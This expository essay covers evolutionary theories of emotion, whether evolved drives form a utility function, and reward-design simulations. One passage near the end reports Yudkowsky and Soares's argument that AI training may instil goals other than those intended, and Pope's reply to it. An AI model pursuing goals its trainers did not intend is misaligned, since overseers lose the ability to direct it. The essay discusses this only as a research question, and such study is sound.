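# Emotions as Products of Natural Selection, and Whether Evolved Drives Can Be Written as a Utility Function

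## Fitness, feelings and the several meanings of utility

Evolutionary accounts of emotion start from the claim that natural selection shaped appetites, pleasures and fears because animals that had them left more descendants than those without them. Biologists, psychologists and economists have studied how much a feeling reveals about whether a life is going well. They have also studied whether a utility function, which economists use to describe rational choice, can capture the motives of an evolved creature.

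A forager might wake hungry, walk to a stand of fig trees and enjoy the first fig, then envy a neighbour with a fuller basket. Her hunger is about food, her pleasure is about the fig, and her envy is about the basket. None of these feelings is about offspring, although on the evolutionary account she has them because of their effect on offspring.

### Fitness, adaptation and the ancestral environment

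Fitness is the expected contribution of an organism's genes to later generations, so an accident doesn't change it. If a falling branch kills the forager at fifteen, she leaves no children, but her inherited design was no worse. For this reason, Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *The Past Explains the Present*, assign fitness to designs and the genes behind them, and object to assigning it to individuals. Fitness also includes more than having children, since a gene spreads when its bearer helps relatives who carry copies of it.

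Tooby, an anthropologist, and Cosmides, a psychologist, helped found modern evolutionary psychology. They define an adaptation in four parts. First, it is a set of traits that recurs from one generation to the next, and that genes build in interaction with stable features of the environment. Second, its genetic basis became established in the species over evolutionary time. Third, it became established because the traits engaged with some recurring feature of the world, the adaptive problem. Fourth, the way they engaged with it passed on their own genetic basis better than rival designs in the population at the time. The forager's liking for sweetness plausibly fits this definition, because ripe fruit was sweet and full of energy for a very long time, and ancestors who sought it out ate better.

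Many traits are by-products of adaptations, or noise from mutation and chance, rather than adaptations themselves. In *Evolutionary Psychology and the Emotions*, Cosmides and Tooby (2000) class sexual jealousy as an adaptation and the bodily wear from long stress as an arguable by-product. They think extreme shyness and other heritable extremes of temperament are probably noise. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse shares their general approach but explains variation between people differently. In his guide *Emotions 12 Things to Know*, he argues that selection itself maintains a range of temperaments because environments and social positions differ.

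A trait's ancestral environment is the set of conditions under which selection built it, which may differ from present conditions. Tooby and Cosmides mean a statistical composite, not a particular place such as the savannah. The composite includes every condition that ancestors met and that affected how well the trait worked, weighted by how often the condition occurred and how much it affected reproduction. The composite for the eye differs from the one for language because selection worked on them over different periods. For humans in general, they use "Pleistocene", the epoch of ice ages, as shorthand, though a few traits evolved later, such as the ability of adults in herding peoples to digest milk.

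There are two good answers to why the forager is hungry. The first is that her blood sugar has fallen and circuits in her brain have responded. Robson (2001), an economist, notes in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* that electrical stimulation of one part of the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, induces feeding, while stimulation of another part suppresses it. The second is that ancestors who felt driven to eat when they ran short of food reproduced more than those who felt nothing. Biologists call an explanation of the mechanism proximate and an explanation of its evolutionary history ultimate. Even a complete proximate explanation of hunger would not explain why animals have these circuits.

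### Emotions as states for recurring situations

The function of hunger is more obvious than that of envy, fear or joy. Two influential articles from 1990, one by Tooby and Cosmides and the other Nesse's *Evolutionary explanations of emotions*, proposed that an emotion is a special state of the whole organism that adjusts attention, physiology and motivation together to suit a kind of situation that ancestors met repeatedly.

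Cosmides and Tooby describe the mind as a large collection of specialised programs for tasks such as finding food, sleeping and watching for predators. Some of these programs would disrupt one another if they ran at once. For example, an animal needs to stay awake while it evades a lion. In their account, emotions solve this coordination problem by switching programs on and off as a group.

Their worked example is the fear of being stalked. Suppose the forager is walking home alone after dark and hears a rustle. She begins to notice faint sounds that she would normally ignore, and she needs less evidence before she reacts, so she catches more real threats but also has more false alarms. Her hunger, thirst and pain recede. Practising a new skill or charming a possible mate no longer appeals to her. She tries to remember where she once climbed a tree, and she now thinks of its branches as a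 hiding place. Blood leaves her gut, and her heart speeds up or slows down depending on whether she is about to run or freeze.

Cosmides and Tooby expect an emotion to evolve only for situations that recurred, had a reliable structure and recognisable signs, made mistakes very harmful, and required several programs to act together. Their examples include being short of food, being chased and having few friends. The situations that produce joy are more loosely defined, sharing only that something has gone unexpectedly well.

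Nesse cautions against asking for "the function" of an emotion, because one emotion can have several. Panic motivates flight, but it also warns companions and changes the body's chemistry. He prefers to name the situation in which an emotion is useful and then the problems it helps with there. He also thinks that emotions overlap, having descended from older, more general states for approaching food and avoiding danger, so they are less neatly separated than an account with one program per situation suggests.

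Nesse and Ellsworth (2009) argue in *Evolution, Emotions, and Emotional Disorders* that emotions feel good or bad because selection builds special states only for situations that have affected fitness, and those situations involve gain or loss. The feeling, however, is only one component of the state. Cosmides and Tooby don't define emotions by experience because they think a person can be in a state of fear without noticing it.

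A large experimental literature supports the claims about the bodily changes in fear and the ease with which animals learn fears. Much of the rest, in both papers, consists of predictions about what a well-built emotion should do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists untestability and storytelling among the standing objections to the school. Tooby and Cosmides reply that an adaptation has to show an improbably close fit between its details and an ancestral problem, by standards such as economy, precision and reliability. This test is fair where investigators know the ancestral problem independently, as they do for predators, but weaker where they must infer it from the emotion. *Tacit Creationism in Emotion Research*, in Emotion Researcher, grants that the approach has not settled what emotions are, and recommends asking instead how they came to exist.

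### Executing adaptations and maximising fitness

Selection spreads some designs at the expense of others, and the forager acts on the mechanisms that this process produced. Tooby and Cosmides think that describing her as ultimately trying to have as many descendants as possible confuses the process with its product. A common way to put this is that organisms execute adaptations rather than maximise fitness.

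Her behaviour at the fig trees shows how the two can look alike. According to the marginal value theorem, a result in foraging theory, the best time to leave a patch of food is when its rate of energy yield has dropped to the best average rate that the whole area allows. Real foragers come close to this. Some researchers would simply conclude that she maximises her energy intake, and through it her fitness. Tooby and Cosmides think the match itself needs explaining. She does not compute an average over the valley. Perhaps she gets bored as the fruit thins out, and the boredom sets in at about the right time because ancestors who left too early or too late ate less.

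The difference between maximising fitness and acting on inherited mechanisms shows when surroundings change. Tooby and Cosmides discuss a proposed mechanism that dampens sexual interest between people who spent their early years in close contact. Among our ancestors, such people were mostly siblings, so the mechanism would have prevented inbreeding. On Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from infancy, and as adults they showed little sexual interest in one another. The proposed mechanism predicts this result, whereas explaining it as fitness-maximising requires some hidden reproductive advantage in avoiding healthy, available, unrelated partners. Children were not randomly assigned to this upbringing, and group norms may have contributed, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the distinction than as evidence for the mechanism.

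The biologist Richard Alexander and the anthropologist Paul Turke proposed that human consciousness, which can imagine scenarios, is flexible enough to make people general maximisers of fitness even in modern conditions. Tooby and Cosmides, who oppose this view, accept that planning is an adaptation and that it lets humans live in many habitats. But they argue that a planner needs goals, and fitness lies too far in the future for people to observe when they act. The goals therefore have to be things like a good meal or sexual satisfaction.

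We can still say that organisms behave as if they maximised fitness under the conditions their ancestors met, and Tooby and Cosmides allow this as a heuristic. But it does little to predict what the forager will do somewhere new unless we also specify which cues she responds to, and the prediction then depends on that description of her mechanisms.

### Four things that go by the name of utility

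Economists, psychologists and biologists mean different things by "utility". We can separate these meanings by imagining that a trader brings the forager's camp a drink sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value. The forager tastes the drink, loves it, and offers a basket of figs for more.

Some writers treat fitness as a kind of utility. Robson, for instance, describes a "biological utility function" that turns each rate of consumption into an expected rate of offspring. By that measure, the drink's only value to her is its water, and the trade is bad.

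Experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels when it happens, which is roughly what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility" in the eighteenth century. The drink has high experienced utility.

Decision utility is the weight she gives an outcome when she chooses. Robson credits the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin with distinguishing it from experienced utility. The two often go together but can differ. By the tenth cup, for example, she may crave the drink as strongly as ever but hardly enjoy it.

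Utility can also mean the numbers used to represent choices, which are distinct from both fitness and feelings. Suppose a person always chooses a drink over figs and figs over roots. An observer can record this ranking by assigning 3 to the drink, 2 to figs and 1 to roots, though 100, 50 and 7 would record it equally well. When her options include gambles, such as a long walk to a grove that may be bare, the spacing between the numbers matters too. A utility function then assigns numbers to outcomes so that she chooses as if maximising their expected value. Such a function exists only if her preferences, meaning the rankings she would act on, meet certain consistency conditions. The numbers need not correspond to any quantity in her head, and they don't measure how much she enjoys anything.

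Writers move between these senses quickly. *The pursuit of happiness*, a study of habituation and comparison in learning agents, discusses a family of economic models and describes evolution in them metaphorically, as an employer who chooses an agent's utility function to make the agent as fit as possible. The employer's goal in these models is fitness, but the agent receives felt happiness.

The terms "reward" and "world-model" help describe how a drive, such as hunger or thirst, leads to a choice. Reward is the internal signal that marks an outcome as good or bad and so shapes learning and later choices. A world-model is what an animal has learned about how its surroundings work and what its actions lead to, such as, for the forager, that the upper grove ripens late or that the short path floods.

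### Two separate questions

None of the four utilities is the same as well-being, which is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers have three main theories of well-being. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well when the person gets what she wants, often on the condition that she would still want it if she were well informed. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship, knowledge and health, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them.

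The first question is whether evolved feelings are accurate guides to well-being. One reason for doubt is that selection, as Nesse writes, shaped the regulation of emotions to "maximize the benefits, not our satisfaction". In *Good Reasons for Bad Feelings* he speaks of "enormous costs to human happiness". *On the beauty of sadness* counts envy among the competitive adaptations that cause psychological pain, and *A multilevel selection model for prosocial well-being* treats happiness as a passing reward for solving adaptive problems. But a feeling that evolved for fitness can still be accurate. Thirst, for example, is a good guide to when the forager needs water.

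The second question is whether a utility function can represent evolved motivations. It concerns the pattern of an individual's choices, and answering either question does not answer the other.

Suppose that she can spend the day at a distant fig grove, at the river or in the shade near camp. Because she envies her neighbour's basket, she always chooses the grove over the river, the river over the shade, and the grove over the shade. A utility function that assigns 3 to the grove, 2 to the river and 1 to the shade fits these choices perfectly, even though envy leads her to a worse choice. The walk exhausts her, she quarrels with the other pickers, and she would be better off by the river on almost any account of well-being. The feelings behind such choices need not be constant. Robson argues that pleasures which adapt to experience can produce results close to those of the standard economic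 theory, in which utility is a fixed ranking.

In another case, each place feels exactly as good to her as it is for her, and the river feels best. But when she chooses between two places, she follows whichever sign is strongest at that moment. She chooses the grove over the river because she smells figs, the river over the shade because she hears water, and the shade over the grove because of the midday heat. No utility function can represent these choices, because it would have to give the grove a higher number than the river, the river a higher number than the shade, and the shade a higher number than the grove. This is true even though her feelings at each place accurately measure how good it is for her.

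## Why selection installs many drives instead of a wish for offspring

Selection spreads the designs that leave the most descendants, but it has produced foragers that want food, drink and sex each for its own sake. A forager that wanted only descendants would eat, drink and have sex only as a means to having children, and would give up any of these once it stopped helping.

Economists explain why selection installs many drives by comparing it to an employer, or principal, who chooses the agent's utility function. The important difference between principal and agent is that only the agent can see its own circumstances. Luis Rayo and Gary Becker use the same metaphor to explain why happiness is relative. The metaphor describes only the end result of selection, and it assumes that selection has had enough time and variation to reach the best available design.

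### A rule for unfamiliar choices

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) considers an animal facing options that its ancestors never met. He uses a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with random payoffs and unknown odds. The forager would face one if her band moved to a valley with two unfamiliar fruits, one red and one yellow, whose quality varied from day to day. An inborn instruction to eat a particular fruit wouldn't help her choose between them.

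Robson shows that a simple rule of thumb is enough if the agent has the right utility function. Vromen, a philosopher of economics, describes the rule in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*. A forager alternates between two fruits and keeps a running total of the difference in utility. Once the difference reaches a preset threshold, she settles on the fruit that is ahead. If the red fruit scores 5, 1 and 6 and the yellow scores 3, 2 and 2, red leads by five, so with a threshold of five she eats red from then on. A higher threshold would make her less likely to settle on the worse fruit after a lucky run, but she would spend longer eating both.

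The rule requires no beliefs about probabilities, and it adapts to any unknown distribution of payoffs. But she must score each meal by how much it adds to her expected number of offspring. If she scored fruit by colour, she would settle just as firmly on the wrong fruit.

Conversely, Robson argues that if any rule is optimal for every distribution, this utility function is implicit in it, so an observer could recover the function from the choices the rule produces. The condition is strict, since an animal that meets only a few kinds of food could do well with a rule that fails elsewhere. Robson has also argued that random environments can favour departures from expected utility.

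The forager's scores come from meals because births are too rare to learn from. She eats every day but may have a child only every few years, and each birth follows hundreds of meals and depends a good deal on luck. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) describes this as a small-sample problem and explains that having utilities for intermediate goals, such as nutrients, reduces it.

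### Inherited and local information

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explain why a forager would need a taste for food even if she reasoned well and understood that eating leads to children. Some relevant information is stable over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food, and selection can build it into her tastes. Only she has local information, such as where the food is today.

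In Rayo and Robson's model, an agent's fitness *y* depends on her action *x* and on a state of the world that nobody observes directly. Inherited information *s* and local information *t* both bear on that state. If she knew both, a desire for offspring alone would lead her to the best action. If her utility function could depend on every detail of her situation, it could assign 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, and she would be an automaton. Rayo and Robson consider both cases unrealistic. People are not born knowing, for example, that having a mate with a compatible immune system matters for their children's fitness, but such mates appear to smell good to them.

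In the remaining case, she knows only *t*, and her utility function reflects only *s*. Rayo and Robson prove that she can still reach the best action if her utility has the form

*U* = *y* + α(*x*, *s*).

The term α(*x*, *s*) is a direct taste for certain actions and comes from the inherited information. One assumption of the proof is that a higher state of the world raises the return to every action.

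Suppose the forager must decide how many handfuls of figs to eat before a lean season, and her fitness falls with the square of her error. Her inherited information suggests ten handfuls and her own reading of the season suggests four, but the inherited information is three times as precise. The best estimate weights each by its precision, which gives ¾ × 10 + ¼ × 4 = 8.5. If she cared only about offspring, she would follow her own reading and eat four. Suppose instead that her utility function is *U* = *y* − 3(*x* − 10)², where *x* is the number of handfuls she eats and *y* is the number of offspring she expects from her own reading. She then eats 8.5, because she dislikes departing from ten for its own sake. By her own estimate she is giving up offspring to eat more, but on average she leaves more offspring than she would by eating four.

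The 3 in this function is λ/(1 − λ), where λ is the inherited information's share of the total precision, here ¾. If her own information is much better than the inherited information, λ is close to zero and she cares almost entirely about offspring, while in the opposite case her taste for ten handfuls dominates.

A utility function of offspring alone would therefore be optimal only by coincidence, because it would lead her to the same action whatever the inherited information was, while the best action changes with that information. However, the result does not show that people have a separate desire for offspring. Because *y* depends on the action and the state of the world, the same preferences can also be written in a form that does not include offspring.

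Rayo and Robson illustrate the role of precision with a trek across Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although rivers are the greater danger because there are so many to cross. People rarely have a good reason to approach a large carnivore, so a strong inborn fear of them does little harm. But hikers have many good reasons to cross a river, and whether they should depends on what they can see. This is an anecdote, and a general fear of predators would explain it equally well.

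### Pleasure as a correction for mistakes

Rayo and Robson assume the forager reasons correctly from her local information. Samuelson and Swinkels assume she makes mistakes, because she has to use the same rule to interpret reliable and unreliable impressions. They think selection can't easily remove this limit. A small mutation can make an animal like carrots a little more, while an inborn understanding of vitamin A would require a far more complicated change to the brain.

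In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, an agent accepts or refuses an option, such as a risky chance to eat. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, and it has a utility of 1. Eating may also carry its own utility bonus. They show that the best bonus is zero only if the agent's judgement is right, on average, when she is torn between accepting and refusing.

In one of their examples, her chance of success if she eats is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and she perceives it exactly. Her chance if she refuses is always one third, but her impression of it varies at random between 0 and 1. Without a bonus for eating, she is torn when the two impressions are equal. In those cases, eating succeeds half the time on average and refusing succeeds a third of the time, so she refuses too often. A bonus of one third corrects this, because she is then torn when refusing seems better by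 one third, and in those cases eating also succeeds a third of the time on average.

The size of a pleasure therefore depends on the error it corrects, so it can be a poor measure of how much the activity matters for fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels note that an agent who likes sex and knows what leads to it doesn't need to enjoy courtship itself.

The error can also vary with the setting. They compare a steak that is ready to eat with one the agent would have to hunt. Hunting conditions change quickly and a hunter can learn about them, so if a trip looks dangerous, it probably is. Her belief that food is plentiful enough to skip a meal is less reliable, because a famine can follow many good years. If steak were pleasant enough to make her always eat one in front of her, she would also go on bad hunts. A better design combines moderate pleasure in eating with discomfort at leaving visible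 food uneaten. In one numerical example, the best values are 1/8 for eating and −1/4 for leaving the food, so the push towards eating is 3/8 when food is in view and 1/8 when it isn't.

This would explain why people put bowls of cashews away before dinner. They would rather not see the cashews, but once the bowl is on the table, eating them feels better than looking at them. Samuelson and Swinkels think such temptation is useful in itself and need not come from a mismatch with modern life.

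They use similar reasoning to explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms. Suppose each walk through a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and otherwise gives no sign of danger. A poisonous mushroom kills 2 times in 1,000 and otherwise causes serious illness. If a forager wrongly believes that both are safe, she stops eating the mushroom after the first meal makes her ill, so her total risk is about 0.2%. But she keeps crossing the swamp, and after a thousand crossings she has a 63% chance of having died. An inborn fear that persists despite apparent safety is therefore more valuable against snakes than against mushrooms.

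### The hungry-thirsty experiment

These models describe the best motives in theory. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, searched for them by testing thousands of possible reward functions in a simulated forager. They used fitness to score the forager's whole lifetime, while the forager learned from a separate reward signal.

The agent lives on a 6 by 6 grid, which barriers with gaps divide into four 3 by 3 areas. One corner has food and another has water, and their locations change from one lifetime to the next. At each step, the agent can try to move in one of four directions, eat, or drink. A meal stops its hunger for one step and adds one point of fitness. Drinking adds none, but a thirsty agent can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

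The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, and its calculations do not include fitness. It estimates the future reward from each action in each state. After acting, it adjusts the estimate towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of its best next action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally acts at random.

Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Each function assigned a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The one that produced the highest average fitness had these values:

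| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent thus gets 0.04 less reward when it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Singh and colleagues call this difference the thirst penalty. They leave out the states without hunger because these are rare, so the higher reward for being fed and thirsty is weak evidence about the agent's usual motives.

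Many of the reward functions beat the best one that depended only on whether the agent ate, and all of these penalised thirst. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and was good only in a narrow range around it. Some other functions kept the agent free of thirst much more of the time, but it then ate too rarely. Under the best function, the agent learned to alternate between food and water. It inherited an aversion to thirst, which was useful in every lifetime, but had to learn where the water was because the location changed between lifetimes.

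A second experiment produced something like curiosity. The agent had to open boxes to get food, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. Under the best reward function, a hungry agent usually received a reward of -0.05 per step, but only -0.01 while one box was half open. The agent learned to open boxes before they contained any food, so it could feed as soon as food appeared.

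Real animals also explore when it brings them no food. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues cite reports of hungry rats that prefer exploring to eating and of monkeys that press a bar to look out of a window. They argue that curiosity is inborn, because children explore very soon after birth, before they could have learned that exploration leads to food. Exploring also stays appealing without further rewards, whereas learned rewards tend to fade.

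### Why rewarding only fitness did worse

An agent rewarded only for eating still has a reason to drink, because drinking allows it to eat. With unlimited experience, Q-learning finds the best behaviour for whatever rewards the agent has. But over a lifetime of 75,000 steps, the simplest fitness-based reward functions, which gave a positive reward for eating and zero for everything else, did very poorly.

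Singh and colleagues suggest that these agents explored too little. The agent's estimates of each action's value all start near zero. If each hungry step gives a small negative reward, the estimates for actions it has tried soon fall below those for actions it hasn't, so it tries something new. If a hungry step gives zero reward, the estimates stay near zero and the agent has no such reason to switch.

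Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) propose a more general explanation in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. An agent with limited foresight, perception or computing power may achieve its designer's goals better if its own goals are different. They tested this with a simulated bird looking for worms at the ends of three corridors. The designer cares only about how many worms the bird eats. Some birds received a reward only for eating worms, while others also received one for actions they had not taken recently.

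The bird sometimes needs to plan eight steps ahead to reach a worm. Without planning, both kinds of bird did equally well because both moved at random. They also did equally well when they could plan eight or more steps ahead. At depths in between, the additional reward helped greatly. A bird that cannot plan far enough to reach the next worm has no reason to prefer one direction, but a taste for novelty makes it search systematically. In some cases, a bird with this taste did at least as well as one without it that planned two steps further.

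In a second test, the bird could plan without limit but couldn't see a worm until it reached one. With the designer's goal alone, it ate less than one worm per 100,000 steps, against about 600 for a bird that moved at random. With the best additional reward it ate about 7,450, and a bird that also kept track of where worms might be ate about 11,530. The additional reward made up for much of the missing ability. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from such a reward.

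The forager cannot trace how each fig affects her grandchildren, so thirst and curiosity could help her in the same way. These simulations show that such drives can raise fitness, but not which drives humans have or what limits produced them. The best thirst penalty depends on the grid Singh and colleagues chose and on the features they allowed a reward to depend on.

### Vromen's objection

Vromen argues that Robson compares too few designs. Robson considers two possibilities: our ancestors had inborn behaviour, or they chose flexibly on the basis of inborn utilities. Vromen adds a third, the specialised mechanisms that Cosmides and Tooby describe. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's research group defends a version of this idea based on simple shortcuts. Behaviour would be flexible because different situations activate different mechanisms. Such mechanisms can be quicker and less prone to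 error than general reasoning when the same problems recur, but they may fail when conditions change.

He also doubts that Robson's rule of thumb is simple, because the forager has to remember a running total over a long trial while doing many other things. An easier rule would be to eat the same fruit again if the last one was good enough and otherwise switch, but a forager who followed it might switch forever. A utility function guarantees success only if the forager also has a good memory, and Robson provides no historical evidence that our ancestors faced such a problem or had such a memory.

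Vromen raises a similar objection to Robson's 2002 argument that a utility function requires less stored information than inborn behaviour. If inborn behaviour requires a stored preference for each pair of foods, ten foods require 45 preferences, and an eleventh adds ten more. With a utility function, the eleventh food adds only one number. Vromen replies that Robson gives no reason why inborn behaviour should work by comparing pairs.

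Vromen's objection doesn't affect Robson's mathematics, and he accepts that Robson's conclusions could be right. The objection also fits the claim that animals have many drives, since specialised mechanisms would produce many. But it casts doubt on the idea that these drives are fixed quantities on a common scale, which a separate reasoning faculty compares. In the mechanisms Vromen describes, desires are partly outputs and can change with the situation. Robson's second result can't settle this question because, as Vromen notes, even wholly inborn behaviour can look as if it maximises a utility function.

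### Contraception and the history of drives

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a historical explanation in his essay *Thou Art Godshatter*. He thinks a creature devoted purely to reproduction is possible in principle. It would not need hunger, because it would eat once it knew that starving prevents reproduction. But it would need an enormous amount of knowledge, and no human had an explicit concept of inclusive genetic fitness before the twentieth century.

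Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan as humans do. Those rewards were closely tied to behaviour but only distantly related to fitness. For example, an apple tastes good today, and its energy helps the animal survive the winter. When human ancestors became better at planning, they planned how to get the same rewards. Yudkowsky argues that this was a much smaller change than rebuilding the whole system around reproduction, which selection could not do because it works by gradual modification.

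Rayo and Robson view the result more favourably. In their model, inherited tastes lead hunter-gatherers to the best possible choices, so selection would not favour replacing them. Yudkowsky thinks a competent engineer would have done better, because a creature with reproduction as its explicit goal could give up a taste once it stopped helping it reproduce. The two views are compatible for stable conditions and differ mainly on what happens when conditions change.

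For our ancestors, a desire for sex led to children whether or not they wanted any. Condoms now let couples enjoy sex while avoiding pregnancy, and as Yudkowsky points out, people have no instinctive revulsion to them. A creature that wanted only descendants would use a condom only when delaying a birth would help it leave more of them.

Rayo and Robson accept that, with contraception, inherited tastes may no longer be best for fitness. They also cite the demographic transition, in which incomes rose while fertility fell, as evidence that people give up offspring for other goods. This evidence is less direct because parents with fewer children may raise healthier or more successful ones, and Rayo and Robson adjust offspring for quality. Contraception does not show that people have no desire for children, since many who use it want children and love them. Yudkowsky counts love for one's children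 among the inherited drives.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use this history as an analogy for artificial intelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that training an AI system towards one goal may give it others, much as selection for finding energy-rich food left people with a taste for sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, had criticised earlier versions of the analogy in 2023, arguing that selection acts on genes, which set up inborn rewards and ways of learning, while each person forms her values through experience. He thinks AI training is more like learning within a lifetime, because it directly adjusts the system that acts. He would compare it to the agent's Q-learning in the hungry-thirsty experiment, not to the search through 3,240 reward functions. If he is right, contraception is weak evidence about AI, though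 his argument leaves open which goals training will produce.

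## How inherited feelings attach to a learned model of the world

Genes can build a taste receptor that responds to sugar and connect it to circuits that make sugar pleasant. They can also build a detector for a dark shape that grows quickly in the visual field, which often means something is about to strike. The nerves that carry these signals follow much the same routes in every member of a species, so selection can build a reaction into the circuits where they end.

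The forager's envy of her neighbour is harder to explain. She has to recognise the woman, know whose basket it is, and compare its contents with her own. She learned to do all this, and her brain may store what she learned in different places than someone else's brain would. Genes can't specify every synapse, or junction between nerve cells, because a human has only about 25,000 genes and something like 100 trillion synapses. Yet people have strong feelings about friends, rivals and status, which they can only learn about through experience.

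### The kinship index

Tooby and Cosmides (2008), in *The Evolutionary Psychology of the Emotions*, propose that the mind stores many quantities that summarise something useful for decisions, such as how reliable the food supply is or how good a friend someone has been. They call these internal regulatory variables. These variables, which are neither beliefs nor desires, get their meaning from the programs that set them and the programs that use them, just as an unlabelled dial means a temperature only because it controls a heater.

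Their best-developed example is the kinship index, an estimate of how closely related someone is. The forager can't perceive genetic relatedness, so on their account her mind relies on two cues. One is whether she saw her own mother caring for the other person as a baby. This cue was very reliable because the babies a hunter-gatherer mother mainly cared for were almost always her own. The forager couldn't have seen her mother nurse an older brother, so for him she relies on the other cue, which is how long they lived together while their parents were still raising them.

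The index affects at least two kinds of decision. It helps set the weight she gives her brother's welfare relative to her own, which Tooby and Cosmides call a welfare tradeoff ratio. If that weight is one half, she will give him her last figs when they are worth more than twice as much to him as to her. The index also helps set his sexual value to her. A high index makes that value strongly negative. If the index is low, the value depends mostly on other things, such as his age and health. The same estimate can produce affection in one situation and disgust in another. The estimate would also be wrong on the kibbutzim, where unrelated children lived together for years.

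In this theory, many emotions work by changing such variables. Anger serves to make another person give more weight to the angry person's welfare, by threatening harm or an end to cooperation. Tooby and Cosmides predicted that physically stronger people would get angry more easily, because their threats carried more force in ancestral conflicts, and they report studies that support this. If the forager keeps a piece of meat and then learns that her sister went hungry, guilt raises the weight she herself gives to her sister's welfare the next time. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that people spend so much time simply feeling because recalculating these weights takes time and attention.

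The kinship index shows how inherited rules could govern feelings towards a brother without an inborn concept of a brother. But the forager's brain still has to link the estimate to her learned ability to recognise this particular man, and the first cue requires her to recognise her mother and notice her caring for a baby. The theory specifies what information the system needs, but explains much less about how inherited circuits get it from a brain that has organised itself through learning.

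### Turner's argument about the genome

Alex Turner, an AI researcher, doubts that genes can connect feelings directly to most learned concepts. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), he starts from a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want a system to value trees, so they plan to give it a utility function that counts the trees in its learned model of the world. They can't write that function before training because they don't yet know which part of the network will represent trees, or how.

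Turner argues that a genetically specified fear of death would face the same problem. A circuit would have to respond whenever a person thought about death, but the concept doesn't form in a predictable place in the brain. He says the same of thoughts about seeking power, cheating on a partner, one's family, and other people's higher status. He accepts that genes could build a detector for cute faces, because the detector could take its input from the eye.

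One possible answer is that concepts form in roughly the same relative positions in everyone, with edges leading to shapes and shapes to people. Turner replies that people born blind develop very different functional areas in the brain. A circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would fail in them, yet they still care about others. He gave less than a 4% chance that selection had found some other way to detect thoughts about people. After a discussion with another researcher, he gave about an 8% chance that the genome has access to several interesting mental events, and later lowered this to 3%. He based these figures on judgement rather than calculation.

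Replies to Turner's essay propose several ways around the problem. The most concrete uses imprinting, the process by which a newly hatched chick becomes attached to its mother. An inherited circuit responds to any large object that keeps moving nearby, which is normally a parent. As the chick learns what this object looks like in detail, the learned recognition gradually takes over. This would explain why young birds can imprint on a human or even a glider. Turner accepts that imprinting exploits simple visual cues, but he doesn't count this as access to an abstract concept, and he asks what cue could reliably pick out the thought that somebody is cheating.

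Another reply is that animals regulated their energy, avoided danger and found mates long before any of them had a cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of the learning in mammals. A newer system that learns to predict the state of the body will be connected from the beginning to the older systems that control these functions. If the forager imagines a stranger with a spear, her heart may race although nothing has happened. Turner agreed that his essay should have discussed this possibility, but he still wanted evidence that the connection extends to abstract concepts.

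Genes might also specify a concept by examples. In principle, a circuit could find the neurons that respond most strongly to a few typical cases, without an exact definition of the concept. For death, the cases might include what follows severe illness and what resembles dreamless sleep. Turner thinks such examples are too abstract for genes to specify. He and his collaborator Quintin Pope also think a special circuit may be unnecessary, since anyone who wants to see her children grow up already has a reason to avoid dying.

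*The heritability of human values* uses behaviour genetics to object that if genes explain part of the difference between people's values, they seem to have some influence on what people value. Turner's answer to this kind of objection is that mathematical ability is heritable too, although our ancestors faced little selection for doing mathematics. Genes might affect how quickly or thoroughly parts of the brain learn. Heritability shows that genetic differences matter, but it doesn't show that any gene builds a detector for a particular concept.

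Much of this dispute is about what counts as direct access. Both sides accept that genes supply simple detectors and that much else is learned. Turner's argument is strong against a circuit that detects a thought at a fixed place in the brain, but much weaker against one that influences what an animal learns. Fear of snakes may depend on such an influence. On one account, people inherit a tendency to notice snake-like shapes, which makes it easier for them to learn to fear snakes.

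### Byrnes's two-part account

Turner's essay builds on the work of Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who has tried to explain how simple inborn reactions could guide a mind full of learned concepts. Byrnes divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a Steering Subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem. The Learning Subsystem builds the world-model and proposes plans. The Steering Subsystem supplies reward and contains inherited reactions, which also serve as training signals for predictors in the Learning Subsystem.

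Suppose the forager has never eaten a fig. When she bites into one, the sugar sets off inborn reactions in the steering part, which makes her mouth water and produces reward. A predictor in the learning part receives signals from across her world-model and sends its output to the steering part. Each time her mouth waters, the predictor adjusts its connections so that it would have predicted the watering a moment earlier. After a few figs, it responds to the sight of a fig tree, and eventually to the thought of one.

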